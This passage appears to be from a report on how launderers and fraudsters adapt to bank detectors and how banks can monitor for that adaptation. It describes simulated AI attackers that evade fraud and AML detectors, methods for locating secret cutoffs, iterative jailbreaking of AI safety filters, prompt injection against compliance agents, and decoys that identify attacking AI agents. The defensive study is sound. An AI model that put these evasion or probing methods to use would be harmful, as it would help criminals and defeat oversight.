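### When it pays to change

The idea behind these simulations comes partly from spam filtering. Spammers learned to fool early filters by adding harmless words to their messages, and when engineers adjusted the filters, the spammers found new tricks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described this as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) and named fraud detection as another field with the same problem. In their model, the adversary changes a message only if it gains more by getting the message through than it loses by making the change, so a spammer won't edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

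Dalvi and colleagues also explained that ordinary methods for handling drift are not enough because they account for data that changes over time, but not for data that changes in response to the detector. If a bank retrains its model on last year's laundering cases, launderers may adapt again to the new model.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, put the idea into a short formula. A decision-maker publishes a rule, and each person then chooses what to present:

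Δ(x) = the y for which f(y) − c(x, y) is largest

- x is the person's true situation, such as a month-old company with no trade.
- y is something the person could present instead, such as the same company with a set of invoices.
- f(y) is the decision on y, +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal.
- c(x, y) is the cost of getting from x to y, measured in the same units as the decision.
- Δ(x) is what the person ends up presenting.

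Being accepted rather than refused raises f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. Someone who expects a refusal will therefore adapt if a change that gets them accepted costs less than 2. Suppose forged invoices would cost the owner of the import company 0.5, and a year of real trade would cost 3. The owner will forge invoices if they are enough for the bank, but will give up if the bank requires a year of trade. By the same reasoning, rapid withdrawal should remain a useful warning sign for longer than inconsistent paperwork.

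The decision-maker can respond by raising the threshold for acceptance until pretending is no longer worth the effort. Finding the best rule is computationally intractable in general, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, but Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some simpler models of the effort involved. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which people score from 1 to 100 and anyone with at least 50 is qualified. Raising a score by one point through pretence takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance. With a threshold of 50, people at 48 and 49 would pretend. With a threshold of 52, nobody below 50 finds pretending worthwhile, so the rule makes no mistakes. But people at 50 and 51, who were already qualified, now have to make an effort to reach 52.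 At a bank, they would be honest newcomers who have to find extra documents.

Keeping the rule secret doesn't remove this problem, because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, as Hardt and colleagues point out. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project in which volunteers donated data to reverse-engineer the company SCHUFA's secret credit scores. Ghalme and colleagues call the extra errors caused by secrecy the "price of opacity". If the bank in the example hid its bar of 52, honest applicants at 50 and 51 might assume they had done enough, and the bank would refuse them. In experiments with loan data, secrecy did the most harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer decisions to learn from.

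This argument strongly supports telling applicants which documents they need, but only weakly supports publishing alert thresholds. Ghalme and colleagues assume everyone adjusts to the rule, whereas few honest customers arrange their payments around a bank's monitoring. In some of their examples, secrecy reduced errors.

### A card thief that learns from each purchase

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew everything relevant about the other. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a spam filter to evade it. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem for card fraud, where learning costs the attacker more.

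The simulated thief was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward. It had a supply of stolen cards and knew roughly how fraud detectors work, but not the settings of the one it faced. It could choose some details of each purchase, such as the amount, but not others. In some tests it couldn't see the recent history of the card or the shop's terminal, though the detector used that history. An accepted purchase earned 1 and a refused one 0. The thief couldn't test the detector without risk, because every attempt was itself a fraud and a refusal could mean losing the card.

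The team used simulated purchases, abstract mathematical data, and about 250,000 real purchases that European cardholders made in 2013, with most details disguised. The two detectors were a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each worked alongside a rule that refused extreme values. For comparison, a simpler attacker imitated genuine purchases from a sample that the learning thief did not have.

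The table gives the average share of frauds that succeeded over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts.

| Data | Details outside the thief's control | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | None | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated | None | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated | Card and terminal history, both hidden | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
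| Simulated | Card and terminal history, both hidden | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real | Three quarters, most of them hidden | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real | Three quarters, most of them hidden | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

In ordinary tests on the simulated purchases, both detectors were right 89% of the time, and they caught 82% and 81% of frauds. But when the thief couldn't see the card and terminal history, the random forest let through 28% of the thief's attempts and the neural network let through 97%. Comparing ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this difference, so a bank should also test a detector against an attacker that learns.

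The thief hardly improved against the random forest when the history was hidden, and it succeeded only about 3% of the time on one of the mathematical datasets when most details were outside its control. When it controlled every detail, imitation often worked better. Lunghi and colleagues are now studying whether detectors would hold up better if they relied mainly on details that criminals can't see or control, which in money laundering would include links to other people's accounts.

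The thief could also lose many cards while learning. In the first row of the table, a 37% success rate over 1,000 attempts means 630 refusals, and so possibly 630 lost cards, before the thief reached a success rate of about 88% over the next 3,000 attempts. The detector stayed the same throughout, and each attempt got an immediate and accurate answer. Lunghi and colleagues say their method is no immediate threat to real systems.

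### Practice on a stand-in detector

A criminal who practised on a private detector would lose no cards or accounts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TransXion*, tested something close to this while building harder test data for AML software. They started with laundering schemes in AMLWorld, a collection of artificial payments from IBM, and had a language model agent rearrange the accounts and payments. In one version, they ran a detector after each change to measure how well it could still find the laundering, and the agent learned to prefer changes that made detection worse.

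The team then tried two kinds of detector on the results: a graph model, which learns from the links between accounts, and XGBoost, the tree-based model that Project Hertha used. The table shows their average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| Version of the laundering schemes | Graph model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Rearranged without a detector's scores | 0.54 | 0.40 |
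| Rearranged with a detector's scores | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Without the scores, the agent made laundering slightly easier for XGBoost to find, so the scores clearly mattered there. They mattered less against the graph model, where changes made without them account for about four fifths of the total fall in precision. Practice on one type of detector can also help the agent evade another. When a tree-based detector guided the agent, the graph model's precision fell further still, to 0.43.

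The agent had two advantages that a launderer would lack. Its feedback summarised the detector's performance, which can't be measured without knowing which payments are criminal. No bank gives customers such feedback. The two detectors also worked on the same artificial payments, so the test shows that the method carries over between types of model, but not whether it would carry over between banks. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AMLGENTEX* that outsiders can't rehearse well because they don't know a bank's detection system, its thresholds or its mix of customers.

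Information about the customer also helps the bank. On the TransXion data, Chen and colleagues gave four graph models a profile of each account holder, and average precision rose for all four, in one case from 0.29 to 0.32. The gain is modest, but a launderer can rearrange payments more easily than make them fit the supposed sender's profile.

AMLGENTEX is a simulator built with the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank. In one experiment, the simulated launderers used three patterns for eight weeks and then switched to others. A detector trained on the first eight weeks generally did worse as the test period moved past the switch, though it recovered for a while because some of the new patterns began like the old ones. But the launderers switched on a set date, whether or not they had been caught. Östman and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated criminals don't learn from detection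 and adjust. A bank could therefore use the simulator to measure how quickly a detector becomes outdated, but not how much the bank's own refusals contribute to that.

### A repeated game with frozen accounts

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) includes such a loop. The title refers to another part of the paper, about how a duty to share information can backfire when banks have reasons to understate what they know. The paper's model also contains a repeated game between launderers and a regulator who can freeze accounts.

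In each round, detection software scores the activity and the regulator freezes whatever scores above a cutoff. The launderer sees which accounts are frozen and estimates the cutoff as the lowest score among them. The launderer then rearranges the payments before the next round, at a cost that grows with the size of the change.

This estimate can't be too low, because every frozen account scored at or above the cutoff. It improves slowly as the launderer loses more accounts. If the scores of frozen accounts are spread evenly over the 400 points above the cutoff, the lowest of nine scores will be about 40 points too high on average, and the launderer would have to lose 99 accounts to reduce the average error to 4 points. The model also assumes that the launderer knows the scores of the frozen accounts, which a real bank would keep secret.

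Ni and colleagues simulated the game on ten days of artificial payments from IBM, using the last two days for testing. They compared a fixed cutoff with a policy that rewards banks for early and accurate warnings. Under the fixed cutoff, the launderers spent 1.81 units on adapting, and detection was 13.7% worse than if they had not adapted. Under the strongest version of the early-warning policy, they spent only 0.05 units, and detection was 1.2% worse. Ni and colleagues explain that when a regulator acts on early signs, launderers gain too little from changing course to make it worthwhile.

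That fits the formula from strategic classification and is a reasonable argument for acting early, but two days of artificial data are weak evidence that launderers would stay deterred. The policy's mathematical guarantee also requires that launderers see each freeze only after a delay. It doesn't show how much this delay helps, because its limit on the regulator's losses loosens as the delay grows.

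Freezing an account early also stops it from producing evidence about the accounts it deals with. In a separate simulation, immediate freezing prevented 49% of the illicit value, while a policy that kept some well-connected accounts under observation prevented 79% but took 2.1 days on average to detect them instead of 1.2. The extra day may be too long for real banks, since stolen money often leaves mule accounts within an hour. Banks could hold payments that a victim has already reported and keep watching accounts where the evidence is less clear.

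### How many answers reveal a cutoff

The form of the bank's answers affects how easily an outsider can find its limits. Suppose a bank scores activity on a 1,000-point scale and refuses anything above a secret cutoff. An outsider who could choose any score, and always got an exact answer, could halve the remaining range with each attempt and find the cutoff in ten attempts, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

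Delaying answers leaves each one just as informative but limits how many the outsider can use in turn. If answers take a month and the bank moves its cutoff every three months, the outsider has time for only three rounds and has to make several attempts in each. Nine simultaneous attempts divide the range into ten parts, so three rounds, or 27 attempts, locate the cutoff to within a thousandth of the original range. If the cutoff moves after every round, the same precision takes 999 simultaneous attempts.

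Delaying answers also makes honest customers wait. In the model by Ni and colleagues, banks invest less in detection the more their customers mind delays and wrongful freezes, because those customers can leave for a less strict bank. A bank can make fewer honest customers wait by delaying its answer only when someone tries again after a refusal, since most honest applicants should succeed the first time.

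**Coarse answers** hide the reason for a refusal. Suppose other checks refuse 20% of attempts, whatever the score, and the bank sends the same message each time. After one refusal, the outsider can't tell whether the score caused it. If the score was acceptable, three refusals in a row would happen only 0.8% of the time. An outsider who repeated each refused attempt until reaching that level of confidence would need about 21 attempts on average. The drawback is that an honest applicant with a blurred photograph isn't told that a sharper picture would solve the problem.

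**Random answers** are sometimes wrong on purpose. An exact yes or no carries one bit of information, but an answer that is wrong with probability *p* carries only 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits. At an error rate of 10%, that is 0.53 bits, so the outsider needs at least 19 attempts on average to find the cutoff reliably. At 25%, it is 0.19 bits, and the minimum rises to 53 attempts.

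| The bank's answers | Attempts needed | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and immediate | 10 | None |
| Delayed, with three rounds before the cutoff moves | 27 | Waiting |
| Delayed, with one round before the cutoff moves | 999 | Waiting |
| One message for several checks | About 21 | No hint of what to correct |
| Wrong 10% of the time | At least 19 | 1,000 of every 10,000 wrongly refused |
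| Wrong 25% of the time | At least 53 | 2,500 of every 10,000 wrongly refused |

Random refusals aren't worth the harm to honest customers. At a rate of 10%, the bank turns away a thousand honest people to make the outsider try nine more times. The bank could refuse at random only when scores are near the cutoff, which would affect far fewer customers, but a launderer could then keep their score a little further from it.

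Braverman and Garg defend randomness for a different reason. It can remove the incentive to pretend. In one of their examples, half the people are qualified, and the others can imitate them with effort equal to half the value of acceptance. No fixed rule gets more than 50% of cases right, because the unqualified imitate the qualified whenever it helps. A rule that accepts everyone who looks qualified, and half of those who don't, gets 75% right. Under that rule, pretending raises a person's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, which is worth no more than the effort it takes, so nobody pretends.

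A bank could hardly accept half of its suspicious applicants. A refused applicant could also try again, and would have an 87.5% chance of being accepted at least once in three independent tries. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may require identical applicants to be treated the same, and that once everyone is honest, the decision-maker is tempted to drop the randomness and use the accurate rule.

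Random reviews would suit a bank better than random decisions. An honest customer chosen for review loses some time but keeps the account, and a launderer can never be sure that a low score is safe.

### How far this carries over to laundering

The simulations most resemble identity checks and blocked payments, where the customer gets a quick and fairly clear answer. They are a poorer guide to transaction monitoring, where the customer usually hears nothing.

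Losing accounts is only a modest deterrent to a simple search. About half the answers in the ten-step search are refusals, so the launderer would lose around five accounts. The Hong Kong syndicate that recruited domestic workers paid at most about US$320 per account, so five would cost up to roughly $1,600, plus any money the bank froze. A launderer who could lose only two accounts would need up to 45 attempts, and one who could lose only a single account would need up to 999. Banks therefore make probing harder by linking accounts, because the launderer can then lose several after one refusal.

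A detector that weighs many details together is much more expensive for a criminal to learn than a single cutoff. The simulated card thief had 630 of its first 1,000 attempts refused. At the Hong Kong prices for mule accounts, losing 630 accounts would cost about $80,000 to $200,000. The comparison is rough because stolen cards and mule accounts are different goods, but it suggests that a bank gains more from combining several signals than from keeping one cutoff secret.

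Real banks' responses are also much less clear than simulated ones. TD Bank took months to close suspicious accounts, and by then a customer could hardly tell which payment had caused the decision. The main syndicate at Commonwealth Bank apparently never learned that the reporting control it was avoiding hardly worked. A launderer also can't choose a risk score directly, since a change that lowers one risk may raise another. Banks also change their software while launderers are probing it.

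However, criminals can pool what they learn. The brokers who open accounts for student aid rings see the results of far more applications than any one ring does, just as the German volunteers together knew more about SCHUFA than any single borrower. The simulations probably overstate how precisely launderers can learn a bank's rules, but launderers can often manage without that precision and may not need to find the cutoff at all, as Da Ying Sze's preference for TD shows.

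Compliance agents could make a bank's answers much clearer than they are today. An agent that tells an applicant which one of eight checks they failed reveals as much information as three yes-or-no answers, since three such answers can distinguish eight possibilities. Honest applicants need some of this information, so the bank can let the agent point out faults they could correct, such as a missing page or an expired document, and keep scores, thresholds and suspected links to other accounts out of its messages.

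## Monitoring for adaptation when confirmed cases arrive late

Giving refused applicants less information slows launderers down, but some will still find a method that works, and the bank has to detect when that happens. Confirmed outcomes, or labels, arrive late or never, so the bank can't promptly count the launderers it approved by mistake, which would be the most direct way. In the meantime it has to rely on indirect signs.

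Most drift-detection software works in one of two ways, as Khan and Sadaoui (2026) explain in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. Some detectors track a model's errors and raise an alarm when the errors become more frequent. This measures actual performance but needs labels, so at a bank it would show how the model was doing months ago. Other detectors compare recent inputs with older ones. They need no labels and can react within hours, but they raise more false alarms because customers change their behaviour for many innocent reasons.

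### An experiment with online purchases

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested how much a bank can learn about a model's condition before labels arrive to show which transactions were fraudulent. Solozobov used a public data set of 590,540 online purchases made over 182 days, with 3.5% of the purchases labeled as fraud. A simple fraud model was trained on the first 30 days and monitored over five further 30-day periods. Card fraud differs from laundering but has a similar delay between decision and proof, and the data set has a label for every purchase.

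The monitoring software worked without the labels. It measured how far the model's risk scores had shifted, how far 52 details of the purchases had shifted, and how uncertain the model was. Solozobov used these measures in a score for how well the available evidence supports the model's decisions:

S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

- C, completeness, is the share of decisions with a confirmed outcome.
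- F, freshness, falls as the latest confirmed outcomes get older. After t days it is e^(−0.02t), or about 0.55 after 30 days.
- R, reliability, is how well the model still recognises fraud.
- P, representativeness, is how closely current purchases resemble the earlier ones.
- A lowers the total when completeness or reliability is too low, so that good values elsewhere can't hide the problem.

All of these range from 0 to 1, and a total below 0.5 means the evidence is insufficient. The software had to estimate R and P from its three measures. Solozobov could also calculate R from the true labels, which showed how far off the software's estimate of R was.

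Solozobov then altered the data in three ways and counted a change as detected if the software's score fell more than 0.05 below its score for the unaltered data.

| Change to the data | Periods in which the software detected it | Final score without labels | Final score with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Purchase details | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Purchase details and labels | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
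| Labels only | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

For the last row, Solozobov relabelled a growing share of the frauds as honest and left the purchases themselves unchanged. The software's readings were the same as for the unaltered data, while the score based on labels fell almost to zero. No software that monitors only the purchases could have detected the change, because the purchases were the same. At a bank, the equivalent is a launderer who recruits people with long, quiet account histories.

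The perfect results in the two middle rows deserve somewhat less weight because Solozobov added so much noise to three of the purchase details that the measured shift was more than 50 times the usual alarm level. Criminals who want to pass as ordinary customers would cause a much smaller shift, and the experiment doesn't show how small a shift the software could detect. Solozobov suggests that detecting mixed changes may be enough in transaction monitoring, because attackers there typically change the inputs too. That seems too hopeful, since Solozobov also warns that fraudsters adapt by copying the statistical profile of honest customers.

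Even in the unaltered data, the score based on labels fell from 0.524 after 30 days to 0.408 after 60, mostly because the confirmed outcomes were getting old. Solozobov proposes checking real outcomes at least every 30 days instead of waiting the 120 to 180 days that labels can take to mature in payment systems. More frequent checks are a good idea, but the 30-day figure comes largely from Solozobov's choice of how fast evidence loses its value. The fraud model was also weak enough to start close to the limit. A bank would have to set its own interval based on how quickly the criminals it faces change their methods.

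### What the population stability index misses

Financial firms commonly measure shifts with the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides its cases into groups, for example by risk score, and compares each group's share of all cases in an old period and a new one:

PSI = the sum, over all groups, of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A group adds to the index whether its share grows or shrinks, so the index is zero only if no share has changed. By a rule of thumb described in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, uses 0.2 instead of 0.25.

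Suppose a bank considers month-old companies with no trading record risky, and their share of approved customers doubles from 2% to 4%.

| Group | Calculation | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Month-old companies | (0.04 − 0.02) × ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) | 0.0139 |
| Everyone else | (0.96 − 0.98) × ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) | 0.0004 |
| Total | | 0.0143 |

The index is about 0.014, a seventh of the 0.1 at which the bank would start to take notice. The risky group would have to reach about 8.6% of approvals, more than four times its old share, to bring the index to that level. The index measures change in the whole population, so it is good at showing that a software update has moved most customers' scores. It may miss a new laundering method, because launderers are few and the method may show up only in a narrow group.

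A bank therefore needs to count approvals in each risky group separately. If it approves 10,000 customers a month, about 200 of them would normally be month-old companies. That number would typically vary by about 14 either way by chance, so a rise to 400 would be unmistakable.

Counting each group separately produces more false alarms. If a bank tracks 200 groups and investigates any rise that chance alone would produce in a given group one month in 100, it will get two false alarms a month on average. It can reduce them by waiting for a larger rise, or by acting only when a second sign points to the same group. The bank also has to choose the groups in advance, and launderers may be in a group it didn't think to track.

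The customary limits also don't depend on the number of cases. With 10,000 cases in each period and only two groups, chance would push the index above 0.0008 about one time in 20, so a value of 0.014 is strong evidence of a real change. With 100 cases in each period and ten groups of equal size, chance produces an index of about 0.18 on average, and the bank would be investigating noise. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives standard errors for the index, which let a bank test whether a shift is larger than chance would explain. Such a test is better than a fixed limit, but it can't show whether the new customers are launderers.

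### Random reviews of cleared cases

Somebody has to investigate some of the new customers to find out whether they are launderers. The bank can take a random review sample of cleared cases and re-examine them in full. Reviewers can start on last week's approvals straight away. They may also notice changes that leave the agent's inputs unchanged, if they have evidence the agent lacked, such as later account activity, a call to the customer or records from another source. FinCEN found that banks often discovered fake documents when they re-examined an account's file, which suggests that second reviews are worth the effort.

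The bank needs to review more cleared cases when bad ones are rarer or when reviewers recognise a smaller share of them. If a share *p* of cleared cases is bad and reviewers recognise a share *r* of those, the bank needs to review ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *pr*) cleared cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad case.

| Cleared cases that are bad | Reviews needed if reviewers recognise every bad case | Reviews needed if they recognise 60% |
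|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9,985 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 199 |

If 0.5% of cleared cases are bad, the bank needs 598 reviews, or 998 if its reviewers miss two in five of the bad cases. At two hours each, 598 reviews would take about eight people a month. A bank can estimate what share of bad cases its reviewers recognise by slipping files with known problems into the sample, much as it can test its screening software with names that should produce a match.

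One bad case doesn't show that the problem is growing. If 0.5% of cases are bad and reviewers make no mistakes, a bank would expect to find 10 bad cases in 2,000 reviews, or 20 if the rate doubled. An alarm set at 16 or more would detect the doubling about 84% of the time and give a false alarm about 5% of the time. Few banks will want to do that many full reviews every month. They could do a few hundred a month and add up the results over a quarter, but the alarm would come later.

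A bank can find bad cases with fewer reviews if it concentrates on risky groups. If 0.5% of all cleared cases are bad, and half of those are in a group that makes up a tenth of cleared cases, the rate in that group is 2.5%, and reviewing 119 of its cases gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. But the bank chooses its risky groups from past cases, and a launderer who has adapted may look like a customer the bank considers safe. The bank should therefore draw part of the sample from all cleared cases, even though most of those reviews will find nothing.

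The reviews also produce labels for customers whom no alert flagged. These labels are valuable for training, since a method without labels found only 6% of illicit accounts in Project Hertha. A bank that retrains its model only on the cases it caught will mostly get better at catching similar cases.

### Signs that someone is probing

All these methods are meant to catch launderers after they have found a way in. A bank can also watch for the probing itself, because it usually takes several attempts, and those attempts must be similar for the person to learn anything from them.

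#### Similar applications and retries

Security researchers face a similar problem with query-based attacks, in which someone sends a model many slightly different inputs and learns from the answers. Defences that judge each input separately can't detect the series. "Stateful" defences store earlier inputs and check for groups of similar ones. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found that judging similar requests as a group cut the success rates of two automated attacks on AI safety filters from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. They also found that attackers who adapted could still succeed.

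A defence that links inputs by similarity alone can miss an attacker who varies them a little more, but linking inputs more loosely groups innocent people together. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) adds a second test, based on how the model's scores change over a series of linked inputs. An attacker adjusts each attempt in response to the last, so the scores follow a pattern that ordinary traffic lacks. This lets the defence link inputs more loosely without raising as many false alarms. It identified every attack series, while the best earlier method found 97%, and it wrongly flagged 6% of harmless series.

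A false alarm rate of 6% is still high for a bank. If 20 of 10,000 repeat applicants were probing, the method would flag all 20 and about 600 honest people. A bank could use such a flag to send an application for human review, but not to refuse it.

Retries after a refusal are easier to interpret because the bank knows what it asked for. An honest applicant usually comes back under the same name with a clearer photograph or the missing page. An application that comes from the same phone and uses the same document template, but under another name, needs a different explanation. Approvals that followed a linked refusal are the most worth reviewing, since they may show which change got the applicant through. To find them, the bank has to keep its refused applications and search them whenever it approves someone.

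#### Scores just inside a cutoff

The test for an excess of cash deposits just below $10,000 also works on risk scores. If a bank gives enhanced due diligence to anyone above a certain score, the number of customers at each score should change smoothly across that cutoff. An excess just below it suggests that somebody has learned where it is. This is stronger evidence than an excess of deposits below $10,000, because honest customers have innocent reasons to stay under a public threshold but can't aim for a secret one.

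Bank staff do know the cutoff, however. An employee under pressure to open accounts may adjust a customer's stated business until the rating drops. The bank should therefore check whether the cases near the cutoff share a branch or a member of staff before it looks for outside probing. It can also move the cutoff and see how quickly the excess of cases near it follows. If that happens within days, the source is more likely someone inside the bank. If it takes months, outsiders may be learning from the bank's answers.

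#### Unusual actions by the agent

Prompt injection may show up in the actions an agent attempts, even when they fail. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks each action an agent proposes before the software carries it out. The detector uses 42 measurements, including the number of retries and denied actions, whether the chosen tool fits the user's request, and how soon the agent tries to send data out after reading a sensitive file. The system allows actions with a low risk score and blocks those with a high one. For scores in between, it can switch off powerful tools, ask for confirmation or send the case for a closer check.

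The detector prevented 92% of attacks in the test, compared with 15% for a classifier that looked only at the latest message and 77% for one that looked at the last three. Each step of an attack looked harmless on its own, so measurements of the whole sequence mattered most. In a separate comparison, using only the measurements borrowed from fraud detection, such as bursts of risky actions and first-time recipients, prevented 87% of attacks.

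The detector recognised only 66% of attack steps, but recognising one step can be enough to stop the attack. Each check takes under five milliseconds, so an agent's speed is not a good reason to leave the detector out.

The detector's false alarms would be a bigger problem. In the test, 90% of its flags were correct, but half of the conversations were attacks. If harmless and hostile steps were about equally common, it wrongly flagged roughly 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct at a bank where one step in 1,000 belonged to an attack. The 12,000 test conversations also all came from templates and covered only four kinds of attack, so real attacks may be harder to recognise.

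Compliance agents are easier to monitor because their work is repetitive. An agent that reads passports should need the same few operations for every applicant, so a bank can list them. If the database refuses an agent's request for another customer's record, the refusal should raise an alarm as well as being logged.

#### Decoys

Decoys, such as the fake customer records that TrendAI recommends, can raise an alarm and also give clues about which AI model an attacker is using. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) studied attacks by AI agents on computer systems. They built fake services that require a visiting agent to name its model or write some text, such as a justification for a change, before it can collect what look like valuable passwords. The text can help identify the model because different models tend to word the same kind of text differently.

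On two of these services, the team identified which of 15 models was behind an attack in 90 to 92% of runs. In a separate test, it identified which of four candidate programs ran the model 92% of the time. Most of the correct model identifications came from agents that gave their model's real name. In a test with six models, when the team instructed agents to lie, identification by declared name fell from 95% to 8%, but identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. With all 15 models and a wider range of tasks, the team could identify the model from style alone about half the time.

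The team tested attacks on servers, not banks. A bank couldn't treat a model's writing style as a sign of crime, because many honest applicants also use chatbots to write their explanations, probably the same popular models. Style could at most support other evidence that several applications came from one source. Decoys are more useful on a bank's internal systems, where an agent that opens a fake customer's file has almost certainly gone wrong, although the cause could be a software fault.

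Decoys also lose their value as attackers learn about them, so Pasquini and colleagues use AI agents to design new ones and test them against simulated attackers. They found that attackers can recognise clumsy decoys. A prompt injection that asked for a model's name failed in all 30 runs, and every attacking agent recognised it as an injection.

### How the signals compare

The first five rows below draw on the framework of Solozobov, who tested only the first two kinds of signal. The other rows are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

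| Signal | Speed | False alarms | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts in inputs or risk scores | Hours | Many, from seasons, new products and software updates | New methods that leave the inputs looking the same |
| The model's uncertainty | Hours | Moderate | Cases where the model is confident and wrong |
| Disagreement between two models | Hours | Fewer, because harmless shifts seldom cause disagreement | Mistakes that both models make |
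| Staff overrides and complaints | Days to weeks | Many, because staffing and policies change too | Launderers about whom nobody complains |
| Early confirmed cases | Days to weeks | Moderate, because reporting habits change | Crimes without a victim who reports them |
| Random reviews | Days to weeks | Few, if reviewers are careful | Rare cases, and those that reviewers can't recognise |
| Similar applications and retries | Hours to days | Moderate, from families and honest retries | Attempts at other banks, or with nothing in common |
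| Scores just inside a cutoff | Weeks | Few, if the cutoff is secret | Launderers who stay well away from it |
| Unusual agent actions | Before the action | Many, when attacks are rare | Text that changes only what the agent writes |
| Decoys | On contact | Very few | Attackers who never touch or who recognise them |

Early confirmed cases are a less reliable guide to a bank's mistakes in laundering than in card fraud. A scam victim may complain within days, but laundering drug money doesn't prompt such complaints. A bank that estimated its mistakes from early complaints would track scam mules fairly well but could wrongly conclude that it had no problem with other kinds of laundering.

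A bank that can monitor only a few of these signals should probably begin with random reviews and linked retries. Random reviews are slow and expensive, but they depend least on predicting what launderers will do. Tracking linked retries adds little expense, because a bank already needs the same links to find forged applications. Shifts in inputs are also worth tracking, mainly to help the bank decide where to send its reviewers. Attackers can also target drift detectors themselves, a danger that Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied for malware in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

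### From an alarm to a changed rule, model or prompt

Suppose a bank notices that the share of approvals going to month-old companies has doubled. It first has to find out whether its customers or its own software has changed, which it can do by rerunning a fixed set of old cases through the compliance agent. If the agent now approves more of them, its instructions, its tools or the supplier's model must have changed. If its decisions are the same, the new applications are different. A language model may decide the same case differently from one run to the next, so the bank should run each case several times and compare the averages.

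If the applications have changed, reviewers should examine a random sample of the newly approved companies. Until they finish, the bank can have a person approve each new application from that group. This delays honest new companies, so it needs an end date, but some temporary measure is necessary because a permanent fix is slow. Solozobov notes that financial firms' testing and approval procedures add to the delay in labels, and that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or more.

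If the reviewers find launderers, the bank can change a rule, a model or the agent's prompt (its written instructions). A rule, such as requiring proof of trade before a young company may receive large payments, is quick to write and easy to explain, but launderers can learn it. A retrained model is harder for them to learn, but retraining requires confirmed cases, and a new laundering method has few. A prompt takes minutes to edit and can describe the method in words, but the edit can also affect unrelated decisions, because the agent reads the whole prompt for every case.

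The bank has to test every change on honest customers as well as on launderers. Malware detection is a good example because it has the same kind of opponent. Malware authors often submit early versions to public detection tools and revise them until nothing flags them. *Trident* (Saul, Chia et al., 2026) used a language model to write 13,998 detection rules from the behaviour of known malware, then discarded any rule that flagged even one of 7,006 harmless programs. For instance, the model had treated changes to a computer's internet proxy settings as suspicious, but 158 of the harmless programs made such changes too. After this and a few technical checks, 8,648 rules remained.

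The remaining rules raised no false alarms on the test programs, but together they flagged an average of 1.6% of harmless programs in the full results. Each rule can make a few mistakes that a limited test doesn't reveal, and these add up across thousands of rules. Using a language model to check programs that matched only a few rules cut the false alarms to 0.24%. A bank should likewise test a new rule together with its existing ones, on cases more recent than those it used to write the rule.

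*Trident* also supports basing rules on behaviour. The F1 score of a conventional malware detector that used surface features of files, such as size and contents, fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year. The full system, which combined such a detector with the behaviour rules and the language model, stayed at 0.975 without retraining. Malware authors can disguise a file much more easily than they can change what it has to do, and launderers can similarly change their paperwork more easily than their payments.

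A bank's test set should include recent honest customers, confirmed launderers and documents with injected text. Some of the launderers should have used older methods, because criminals may return to those methods once a bank stops looking for them. The bank can then run the new version of its agent alongside the old one on live cases, without letting the new one decide anything, and have people examine the cases where the two disagree. This shows how many more honest customers the change would inconvenience, which old test cases can't show reliably.

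After the release, the bank should apply the new version to everyone it approved while the weakness was open. Otherwise launderers who had already got in would keep their accounts. It should also record the date and the exact version, so that staff can see whether the release might explain a later shift in the figures, and keep the old version in case the new one fails. A fall in approvals of month-old companies would be encouraging, but the bank should also look for a rise in approvals of other groups, in case the launderers have bought older companies instead.

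### What US supervisors expect

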